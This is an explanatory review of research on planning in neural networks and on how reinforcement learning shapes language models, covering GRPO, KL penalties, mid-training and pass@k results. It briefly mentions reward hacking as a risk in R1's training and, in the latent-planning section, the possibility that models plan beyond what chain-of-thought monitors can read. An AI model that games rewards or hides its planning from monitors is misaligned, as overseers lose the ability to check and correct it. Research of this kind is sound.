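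Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found shorter plans in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a network with search, but they switched off the search and studied a single pass through the network. They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. A simple probe could read the network's best move two turns ahead, after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy.

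To test whether the network used this information, Jenner and colleagues replaced its activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. When they did this to the square where the later move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The log odds fell by an average of only 0.55 when they chose the most important of the squares with no special role in the puzzle.

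The puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, so the experiment doesn't show that Leela plans every move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) concludes that learned habits can override the look-ahead, so the network may find a good sequence of moves and still play something else. Networks of Leela's type also learn partly by predicting the moves that the search program prefers. Leela is therefore partly imitating a planner, which makes it an unclear case of planning learned from reward alone.

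A fifty-step plan in Sokoban can't be compared directly with a plan for one line of verse. The Sokoban networks were trained on a single game for a very long time, and they can keep updating a plan between moves. A language model can write out its plan as text, so it has less need to hold the plan in its activations.

### How deep latent planning goes

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how much difference it makes for a model to write out its steps. They used Bachmann and Nagarajan's task, in which several roads lead out of a town square, but asked only for the first village on the road to the station. The model had to answer immediately, so it could beat chance only by tracing the road in its activations.

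Xu and colleagues found that a small network could learn the task for roads three villages long, though not four, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan had reported complete failure. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five villages after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off, reached seven when the prompt contained worked examples. These figures are generous, because a model passed at a given length even if it beat chance with only one of the numbers of roads tested.

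Models trained on roads of length five could sometimes solve roads of length eight, but models trained on lengths six to eight never did better than guessing. So a network can carry out a longer plan than it can discover from right and wrong answers alone. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the route backwards from the station, the models solved roads of length 20 after only 20 training updates.

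Even when models write out their reasoning, they seem to look only a little way ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the upcoming steps of a model's chain of thought. For the next two steps, the probes' top five guesses included the right answer more than half the time. The probes could predict further ahead only on tasks with a regular pattern. Because this evidence comes from probes alone, it shows what the activations contain but not how the model uses that information.

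If these limits hold more widely, a model that needs a long plan will have to write it down, where people can read it. Xu and colleagues think this supports monitoring the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. But their task has no shortcuts or partial clues, and models may be able to plan further ahead without writing on real problems that have them.

### Planning puzzles

Blocksworld is the oldest of the standard planning tests. The solver moves blocks one at a time to turn one set of stacks into another. PlanBench, a benchmark from the early 2020s, used Blocksworld tasks with at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps. Early language models did badly on these tasks, and some could not solve any when researchers replaced the meaningful names with random ones. Several influential papers concluded that language models cannot plan.

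*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems, with 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. Classical planners, programs that search for a valid sequence of actions, had 30 minutes per task.

| System | Tasks solved, of 360 | With names replaced by random strings |
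|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results show that language models can plan, contrary to the old claim that they cannot. Some of the plans had hundreds of steps. Gemini's reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight domains even under random names, so memory of similar problems may have helped. But in the four it didn't recognise, it solved almost as many tasks as it had with the original names.

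GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks in one domain that involves many repeated actions, but only 16 in Rovers, where the classical planner LAMA solved 34. The classical planners also needed far less computing power. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1 probably came from training for reasoning.

Solving a puzzle doesn't necessarily take much search. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld tasks in which each block needed for the goal stands in a different tower. The shortest plan clears the blocks on top of each goal block and then builds the new tower. Its length is

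$$C = \sum_{b} 2\,d_b + 2(g-1)$$

where g is the number of goal blocks and d_b is the number of blocks on top of goal block b. With three goal blocks under two, zero and four others, this gives 2 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 16 actions. Nothing here requires comparing alternatives, once the solver knows the procedure.

Gemini found the shortest plan for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA had difficulty at about 25. Bohnet and colleagues describe Gemini's successful plans as strictly optimal, but they also report that it solved about 58% of these tasks and only 21% optimally, which is hard to reconcile. When two goal blocks shared a tower, the simple procedure no longer gave the shortest plan. Gemini still solved about 58% of the tasks, but only 10% optimally, and its plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. This suggests that it was writing out the steps of a familiar method and had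 no equally good alternative when that method stopped working.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) finds a similar split across models. Operational reasoning improved strongly with model size and with written reasoning, but structural enumeration, the ability to explore many combinations of states, hardly changed with size and did not improve with written reasoning. *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?* (2026) likewise reports that models which plan directly fail once problems become too complex. Some did much better when they translated the problem into a program for a solver, but the solver, rather than the model, did the search.

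Scores also depend on the prompt. In updated results from *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025), GPT-6 Sol scored near the top on most Blocksworld measures when the prompt used a formal planning language, and near zero when it was a plain request. A gap that large may reflect the form of the answers as much as the model's planning.

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a solver moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Well-known papers reported that language models failed beyond about six discs. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) found that GPT-5-mini solved 73% of the paper's Hanoi tasks alone, and 91% as part of a system of several agents.

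Models trained specially for such puzzles do even better. Sturtevant, in *LLM Planning Success*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reported success rates of 99% or higher on the Tower of Hanoi and variants of Blocksworld, with some failures to generalise. *Planning with Transformers* (2026), which covers the same puzzles, shows that such failures can depend on how much of the problem a model has seen in training. On one set of block puzzles, 30 training instances were enough for perfect scores at every size from 6 to 22, while with five instances, success ranged from 76% to 100%. On the Tower of Hanoi, success fell from 100% to 33% as the researchers held back more problems from training.

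### Plans without lasting goals

The prompt for a planning puzzle includes the goal. A model that solves the puzzle can find a sequence of actions that reaches a given goal, but its score is not evidence of what it would try to achieve if nobody gave it a goal.

The rhyming experiments have the same limit. "Rabbit" was a goal only in the sense that the model wrote towards it for one line. When the researchers injected "green", the model usually wrote towards that instead. Hanna and Ameisen note that the features they found appear to represent the planned word and aren't specific to planning. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the model has a preference that lasts beyond the sentence, let alone one about the state of the world.

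The Sokoban agent comes closer to having a goal of its own, though only one goal in one game. Training rewarded it for getting boxes onto targets, and its plans served that goal. It also revised its plans when the researchers made walls appear or disappear, which it could not have done by following a table of fixed turns like the trained walker's.

Looking for a hidden goal in a language model would require a different experiment. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a larger action, such as a refusal or a piece of advice, and tracing back through the network to what caused it. They say few researchers have tried this so far.

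## How does training on results change a language model?

The Sokoban agent started as a network that could not play and learned from rewards alone. RL on a language model starts with a network that can already write plausible text on almost any subject, and makes some of that text more likely and some less likely. The effect of RL therefore depends heavily on what the model tended to write before.

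### Eight attempts at one problem

The best-known algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *OR Else* (2026) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper. For each question the model makes several complete attempts, or rollouts. A program scores each attempt, and the algorithm compares the score r with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

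An attempt's advantage, A, is its reward minus the mean reward of all the attempts, divided by their standard deviation. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to add up the primes below 20 and gets the right answer twice. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make every token in the two correct attempts more likely and every token in the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The model then makes new attempts, and the process repeats.

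| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, but the model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong. The exact values depend on the group size and on how the programmer computes the standard deviation. In the example, dividing by seven instead of eight would give +1.62 and −0.54.

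GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a wrong attempt contains nine sound steps and one mistake, training makes all ten less likely. The method can still work because sound steps also appear in successful attempts, while mistakes appear mostly in failed ones, so the difference emerges over many groups. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO avoids the computation that network requires. Both algorithms also clip their updates to limit how much one batch of attempts can change a token's probability.

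In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to a base model without supervised fine-tuning. They rewarded correct final answers and a required format, but put no constraints on the reasoning itself. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for about 5.3 million attempts in all. The model's average score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches.

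The output of this model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the released model, R1, also had supervised fine-tuning and further RL. A learned reward model scored answers to general requests, which no program could check. Guo and colleagues used those scores only in the last 400 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) thought R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on RL for language models.

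### How far a reward can move an answer

Developers often add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's probabilities away from those of a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before RL. For a given question, training then tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where π is the model in training, y is a complete answer, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π is

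$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve the second formula for r(y) and put the result into the first. The objective becomes β log Z − β D_KL(π‖π*). Its first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference model gives the one correct answer a probability of 0.001, the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others, and β is 0.1. The correct answer's weight is 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 22.03, and the other answers keep their combined weight of 0.999. The correct answer's new probability is 22.03 / (22.03 + 0.999), or about 96%. If β were 1, it would rise only to about 0.27%.

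An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, since zero times any number is zero. A language model's probabilities are never exactly zero, but very small ones have almost the same effect in practice, because training can reinforce only the attempts the model makes. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has about a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 16 attempts. If its probability were one in a billion, R1-Zero would have had only about a 0.5% chance of producing it, even if all 5.3 million attempts had been on that one question.

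The formula treats each question separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. An answer that takes 20 steps, each with a probability of 70%, has a probability of 0.08%. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 95%, the probability of the long answer rises to 36%, even if the model has never produced it. So RL can raise the probability of an answer that was too rare for it to reinforce directly. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in large models.

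The reference model can change during training. Guo and colleagues set β to just 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed change within each stretch of training but did not keep the final model close to the base model. This leaves open whether a stronger penalty would restrain an advanced agent.

### What exploration adds and what it costs

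Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning (RL) improved path-finding because the model discovered correct paths missing from its examples. Supervised training doesn't fill such gaps. If one example leads from A to B and another from B to C, minimizing the training loss doesn't require the model to learn that it can get from A to C. In a version based on Blocksworld, where each node is an arrangement of blocks and each link is a legal move, supervised training gave little weight to some legal moves that were rare in the data, while RL captured them better.

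Wang and colleagues prove that if valid paths get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, policy gradient training drives the probability of a wrong path between training pairs to zero. They also prove that this training tends to reduce variety, which explains why their model ended up with one path per pair. Suppose a model splits its attempts between two equally good routes. Both get the same reward, so on average the updates don't favour either. But one batch may happen to contain five walks by the first route and three by the second, which makes the first more likely in the next batch. Nothing in the training pushes the model back towards an even split, and by the theorem, each update is expected to leave it at least as far from an even split as before. In GRPO this drift would stop once every attempt in a group succeeded, since all the advantages would then be zero, but by then the model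 may already have lost some of its routes.

A KL penalty preserves variety, but it also keeps good steps that the base model rarely took from becoming very common. In Wang and colleagues' solution, each possible next node has either probability zero or its base probability multiplied by an exponential, as in the formula above. In place of the reward, the exponent uses the chance that choosing this node leads to a valid path, given how the model continues. The penalty helps when the base model is already capable but hinders training when it is weak.

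Wang and colleagues compared this with Q-learning, which teaches a model to estimate the future reward of each possible next step. When the model was rewarded only at the end, its estimates became the same for nearly every step towards a given target, and accuracy fell almost to zero. When it also lost a point for each illegal step, it learned which steps were legal and led to the target, and it kept all the valid options. It could also learn from another model's attempts. But scoring every step requires a checker with access to the whole map, and developers seldom have one for real tasks.

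An experiment on actual planning problems points to the same conclusion, though with early models. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, fine-tuned a language model on plans of 3 to 16 actions and tested it on plans of 17 to 32. Fine-tuning alone generalised poorly, while RL raised the share of valid plans by 7% and of executable ones by 9%. However, RL still partly rewarded imitation, because the reward for a failed plan was the length of the longest unbroken stretch it shared with a reference plan, as a fraction of the whole.

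A model's own attempts may be useful for reasons besides exploration. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that sampling from a model can't create information about what people prefer. Yet in its experiments, a small model that learned to summarise directly from human preferences beat human-written summaries 49.7% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. When the researchers used the same preferences to train a reward model, and used it to rank the model's own attempts, the figure was 56.1%. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one, so the reward model narrows down which ways of writing are worth considering.

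### Choosing too soon

A system that learns from results needs to try actions whose results it doesn't yet know. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested whether Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters do this. A model could press coloured buttons in a room 50 times. The buttons gave different random rewards, and the prompt listed the model's earlier presses and their rewards.

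The models tended to try a few buttons and then stay with the best one so far. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them and the two larger ones 65%. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. They made most of their new choices in the first ten presses. When the models could not reason in writing, they tried only a quarter of the ten buttons.

The smallest model also seemed to copy from its input. When Schmied and colleagues gave it a history in which one button appeared many times, it chose that button 96% of the time, regardless of the reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it still explored too little.

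Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain this. The researchers asked the largest model to use a standard method called UCB, which adds a bonus to each button's average payout. Buttons with fewer presses get a larger bonus, so the method keeps checking neglected options. The model identified the right button in its written calculation 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases it still pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

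Schmied and colleagues then used RL to fine-tune the two smaller models on their own reasoning and the rewards that followed. This had several effects:

- Both models chose better buttons overall.
- The smallest model tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons, although its exploration fell at first.
- When a button had appeared up to ten times in the history, the smallest model's rate of copying it fell from 70% to 35%. The rate stayed high for buttons that had appeared many more times.
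- In noughts and crosses, the smallest model went from losing nearly every game against a strong search program to drawing on average.

The model still explored less effectively than UCB. Its exploration improved much more when the researchers added a reward of 1 for pressing a new button, which raised the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%. Ordinary rewards had given the model only a weak reason to explore.

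Schmied and colleagues also fine-tuned models to imitate UCB, using 32,000 of its recorded games, and these models did about as well as UCB itself. So a model can learn to explore by copying a good explorer, but ordinary text may contain few examples of good exploration. These were small models from 2024. The researchers expect larger models to behave similarly, but they did not test the most capable ones.

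### Preparing a model for RL

If a model never completes a task, training has no successes to reinforce. A base model working as an agent may have this problem. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) notes that pretraining text contains almost no records of agents calling tools and responding to the results. Developers of coding models such as Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5 therefore add a stage called mid-training, which uses the same next-token objective as pretraining but on hundreds of billions of tokens that are closer to the agent's future work.

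In Singhal and colleagues' recipe, about 41% of the tokens come from proposed code changes and the problems they address. Whole code repositories make up 20%, repeated pretraining data another 20%, and records of agents at work 10%. The rest includes commit histories, logs and other long documents. In the agent records, the model learns to predict what the agent wrote but not what the tools returned. Earlier models produced some of these records, so the model is partly imitating other AI systems, which may have been trained with RL.

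Most of the improvement came from the agent records. A 30-billion-parameter model without mid-training solved 59.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses problems from real software projects. It solved 60.5% after mid-training on 100 billion tokens without agent records, and 63.5% when the mid-training included them. All three versions received the same fine-tuning. Singhal and colleagues keep the share of agent records small because very long training on example answers can reduce how much a model later gains from RL. They measured these scores before any RL, so the scores are only indirect evidence that mid-training helps RL.

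Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how earlier training affects RL. They trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems told as stories in settings such as a zoo or a school. When stories from one setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to teach the models to solve problems in that setting. With 1%, RL succeeded on problems with up to 20 operations, even though the pretraining examples from that setting had only two. For the same amount of computation, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

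Real models differ in a similar way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that one GRPO recipe greatly improved Qwen models but failed on Llama models, which lacked mid-training rich in reasoning. The Qwen models already corrected themselves sometimes, so RL could reinforce that behavior. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which Llama models caught up with stronger Qwen models after suitable mid-training.

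*REDSearcher* (2026) splits mid-training for agents into two stages. The model first practises separate skills, such as planning and grounding its answers in facts, and then practises long exchanges with an environment. *MidTool* (2026) found that mid-trained models started reinforcement learning with higher rewards and improved faster. Models without mid-training nearly caught up on the training tasks but did worse on other tests of tool use.

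Mid-training isn't always essential. R1-Zero could start RL straight from a base model because that model already solved some competition problems. Agents need mid-training more, since their work requires a long series of actions that people rarely write down.

### Does this count as reinforcement learning?

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual method simplifies RL until little of it remains. In a standard RL problem, an agent's actions change its surroundings, often unpredictably, and the agent has to learn which actions led to later rewards. When a model answers a maths question, its surroundings are just the text so far, and each action adds a token to the end. The model gets a single reward when the answer is finished, and the method splits the credit equally among the tokens. The whole answer then works like a single choice from an enormous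 number of possible answers, which researchers call a contextual bandit problem, with the question as the context.

Samineni and colleagues show that, with some further simplifications, GRPO becomes almost the same as repeated supervised fine-tuning on the model's own checked answers, except that training also makes wrong answers less likely. On school maths problems, Qwen3-8B scored 91.5% with this simpler method and 92.1% with GRPO. The gap was larger on a puzzle that involves combining numbers to reach a target, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 65.9% with the simpler method and 71.4% with GRPO.

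"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" also questions whether longer answers are a sign of better reasoning. A common version of GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the answer's length. A long wrong answer then gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so training can favour long wrong answers over short ones. Dr. GRPO, a corrected version, removes this division. The bias can't explain R1-Zero's higher accuracy, but it is a reason not to treat length alone as evidence of reasoning.

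*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a different kind of evidence for the objection. It found that RL and supervised fine-tuning change the structure of a model's weights in very similar ways. This doesn't show that the two are effectively equivalent, as the paper infers, because similar patterns of change can still produce different behaviour, depending on what the model learned from.

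The objection is largely right about the mathematics, where it agrees with Wang and colleagues' theorem. But the simpler method is still not imitation of people, because the model produces the answers itself. A bandit problem is also an RL problem, though a very simple one. The conference abstract of *RL in Name Only?* says that RL "writ large can be a great tool" for language models.

The comparison with a single button press doesn't fit a model that uses tools. Suppose a model has to fix a bug. It runs the tests, reads an error message, edits a file and runs the tests again. The model didn't write the error message and may not have been able to predict it, and its edit changes the next test results. Developers now train models on many such tasks. *Post training with RL* quotes DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model, which describes more than 1,800 artificial environments and 85,000 prompts.

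Training often still shares credit crudely across steps. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) describes group-based methods in which each attempt is a full episode of interaction and gets a single number for success. A pointless search in a successful 40-step run therefore gets as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug. Some training assigns credit more precisely. In the button experiments, Schmied and colleagues credited each press only with the rewards that came from then on, as in standard RL.

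Even a single reward at the end of a task can reinforce actions taken much earlier. For example, a coding agent may get no reward for running the tests first, but if attempts that start this way succeed more often, training will make the agent do it more often. The agent may then run the tests because it expects them to help, or merely out of habit.

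## How much of a model's ability comes from imitation?

Nearly every commercial model has had both imitation training and RL, so people disagree about how much of a model's ability comes from each. In his July 2026 essay, Byrnes argues that language models still get most of their ability from imitation, counting everything a model gains between random weights and its finished form. He compares RL's contribution to an elephant and imitation's to Mount Everest. He accepts that RL matters, and he expects companies to use more of it.

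Other people start measuring much later, after pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training and more RL. That is the analysts' claim, not OpenAI's. Even if it is right, it doesn't contradict Byrnes, because RL could explain most of a model's recent improvement but only a small part of its total improvement from random weights.

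### Information per token

Byrnes's first argument is that RL supplies far less information than pretraining for the same amount of computation. The numbers come from philosopher Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025). One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Most text is partly predictable, so Ord estimates that each token offers about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

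An RL attempt at a checkable task ends in success or failure, so the result provides at most one bit of information. If the attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For an agent's task of a million tokens, the rate is three million times less than in pretraining. A result provides a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely, and it provides less the more predictable it is. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, each result provides 0.47 bits on average, and if it succeeds 1% of the time, 0.08 bits.

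Byrnes infers that if RL used half the computation, it might still supply only 0.01% of the information. He adds that RL would then account for about 0.01% of the change in the weights, unless the learning rates were very different. This second step is doubtful because in GRPO, a single reward changes the probability of every token in an attempt, so a few bits of feedback can produce a large update. A researcher quoted in the discussion under the essay does say that post-training changes models little overall, but that finding doesn't follow from counting bits.

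Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. He adds that a reward for partial success could carry more than one bit. Some information is also more useful than other information, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment seldom does. He guesses that RL can teach a narrow skill to great depth but won't produce the broad, unplanned abilities that came with each larger round of pretraining.

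The AI researcher Beren Millidge puts more emphasis on the difference in value between RL's bits and pretraining's. He was puzzled that RL can clearly improve a model in as few as ten training steps, which pretraining can't do. He thinks this is because RL's few bits are all about whether the model completed the task, which is what the developers care about. Most of pretraining's bits are about other things, and for any one task they are mostly noise. If he is right, RL can make only small, precisely targeted changes to a model, so it needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time.

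Millidge calls his account speculative, and one piece of his evidence is weak. He says that fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers works less well than RL because the signal from predicting every token overwhelms the signal from success. But selecting the successful answers already uses the success signal, and Wang and colleagues' theorem and Samineni and colleagues' experiments both indicate that the two methods are similar. His main point doesn't depend on this comparison.

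One commenter objected that the most important things about a model may take very little information to specify. Pretraining teaches a model an enormous number of facts, such as which pastry a Norwegian bakery is known for. A model's goals, its general reasoning and its ability to learn from a prompt might need few bits by comparison, just as a complete RL training program fits in 500 lines of code. If RL mainly changes these, its share of the information is a poor measure of its effect on what the model does. Byrnes called this a reasonable position overall, though he thinks pretraining also shapes goals.

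### Readable reasoning

Byrnes also points to the reasoning that models write before they answer. This reasoning is readable because models learned to imitate human text. The reward in RLVR usually depends only on the final answer, so nothing in that training keeps the reasoning readable, and one would expect it to become more efficient and harder to follow. With enough drift, it would look like random tokens from many languages. The reasoning of current models can be odd, but it is nowhere near that, which Byrnes takes as evidence that RL hasn't changed them very much.

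Several commenters doubted the inference. Readable text may leave out or misrepresent the computation behind it. Mathematicians often say they couldn't at first put their insights into words, yet they write them down in familiar terms. Ordinary language may also be an efficient way to reason about many subjects, in which case RL would be unlikely to replace it.

Byrnes replied that he took readable text to rule out a total transformation, but not some new ideas. He compared a teenager in her first number theory class with the same person years later, working on some of the most advanced mathematics. Her later notes would mean nothing to her younger self, even the parts written in words. People who already know the field can usually follow a model's reasoning, so he thinks RL has changed models much less than those years changed her.

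Developers also partly choose how readable a model's reasoning is. DeepSeek, for example, added supervised fine-tuning to R1 because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read. When a company trains a model to write readable reasoning, we can infer less about how much RL would have changed its reasoning without that training.

### What companies pay for

Companies still buy large amounts of text for imitation, including worked reasoning by experts, and Byrnes argues that they wouldn't do so if RL alone were enough. He cites an estimate that each leading company spends $10 billion to $15 billion a year on data, but this figure also includes RL environments, and he couldn't separate the two kinds of spending.

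Reporting from February 2026 weakens this argument. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on RL. Companies therefore pay people partly for tasks and ways to check them, not just for examples to copy.

There are few figures for how much computation goes into RL. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining. Byrnes cites a guess of 20% for RL's share in 2026 and says the true share could be above half. The marketing firm Digital Applied (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said it had used more computation on post-training its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base. But post-training can include more than RL, and a specialised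 coding model isn't a good guide to what the largest laboratories do.

Another commenter asked why companies would spend even 20% on RL if it is so inefficient. Byrnes answered that no cheaper way is known to get the same improvement, except imitating a model that already has it, which can't take anyone past the best existing model. A second reply was that companies consider how much improvement the next dollar buys. If the reducible part of the pretraining loss shrinks with computation C as C^−0.05, ten times the computation removes only about 11% of it. RL can then be the better use of money even if pretraining supplied nearly everything the model knows. How companies split their budgets is therefore evidence about where the next improvement will come from, but it is little evidence about where existing abilities came from.

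### Bits of selection

Byrnes's most explicit calculation uses what he calls "bits of selection". This is the number of times that training doubles the probability of success:

$$\text{bits} = \log_2\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

In his made-up example, a network with random weights has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of completing a task. This is about the chance of picking 20 particular tokens in a row from a vocabulary of 100,000. Imitation raises the probability to 0.1%, and RL then raises it to 90%:

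$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}} \approx 322 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.9}{10^{-3}} \approx 10$$

By this calculation, imitation therefore gets 97% of the credit, but most of those 322 bits have little to do with the task. A model that writes fluent English but completes the task only once in a million attempts would already have 312 bits, though it would be too unreliable to use for that task. Longer answers increase imitation's share, because every extra token makes a random network less likely to succeed.

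So the measure answers Byrnes's question of how a network gets from random weights to a finished model. It doesn't show what a user would lose without RL, which in this example turns a tool that almost never works into one that nearly always does. Byrnes agrees that this difference is a big deal.

### A thousand attempts at one problem

The 0.1% in the example stands for a real finding, that base models can often solve a problem if they get enough attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

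$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on mathematics, and related models on coding and on questions about images. The RL versions did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then usually overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

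They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it as training went on:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

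Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 95% and zero. Its average success rate rises from 10.5% to 47.5%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the model would solve both about 92% of the time before RL, and would never solve the second afterward.

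Coverage did not always fall. After 150 training steps, the same model did slightly better than its base on another test, MATH500, even with 256 attempts (97.2% against 96.2%). It fell behind only with longer training. But on the AIME 2024 competition, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while an RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In coding, an RL model solved at least one problem that its starting model never did.

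With so many attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that were easiest to guess, and found a similar pattern in the remaining 18. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, its reasoning was sound in five of six clear cases, a very small sample. The coding results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

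Yue and colleagues conclude that the abilities of current RL models are bounded by their base models. They found no such limit for a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The fine-tuned model did better than its base at every number of attempts. It improved by imitating R1, but R1 had learned to reason partly through RL, so the improvement should count as RL under Byrnes's rule for such cases.

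### Longer training

ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion, that RL can find solutions entirely absent from the base model. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual, on tasks that included logic puzzles as well as mathematics. They used GRPO with a KL penalty, replaced the reference model from time to time, and took other measures to keep the model's answers varied. They report that the trained model always solved some tasks that the base model never solved, however often it tried.

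The graphs in the ProRL paper stop at 256 attempts, so it is hard to establish that the starting model would fail on a problem however often it tried. That model had also already been fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, so it was not a base model in the usual sense.

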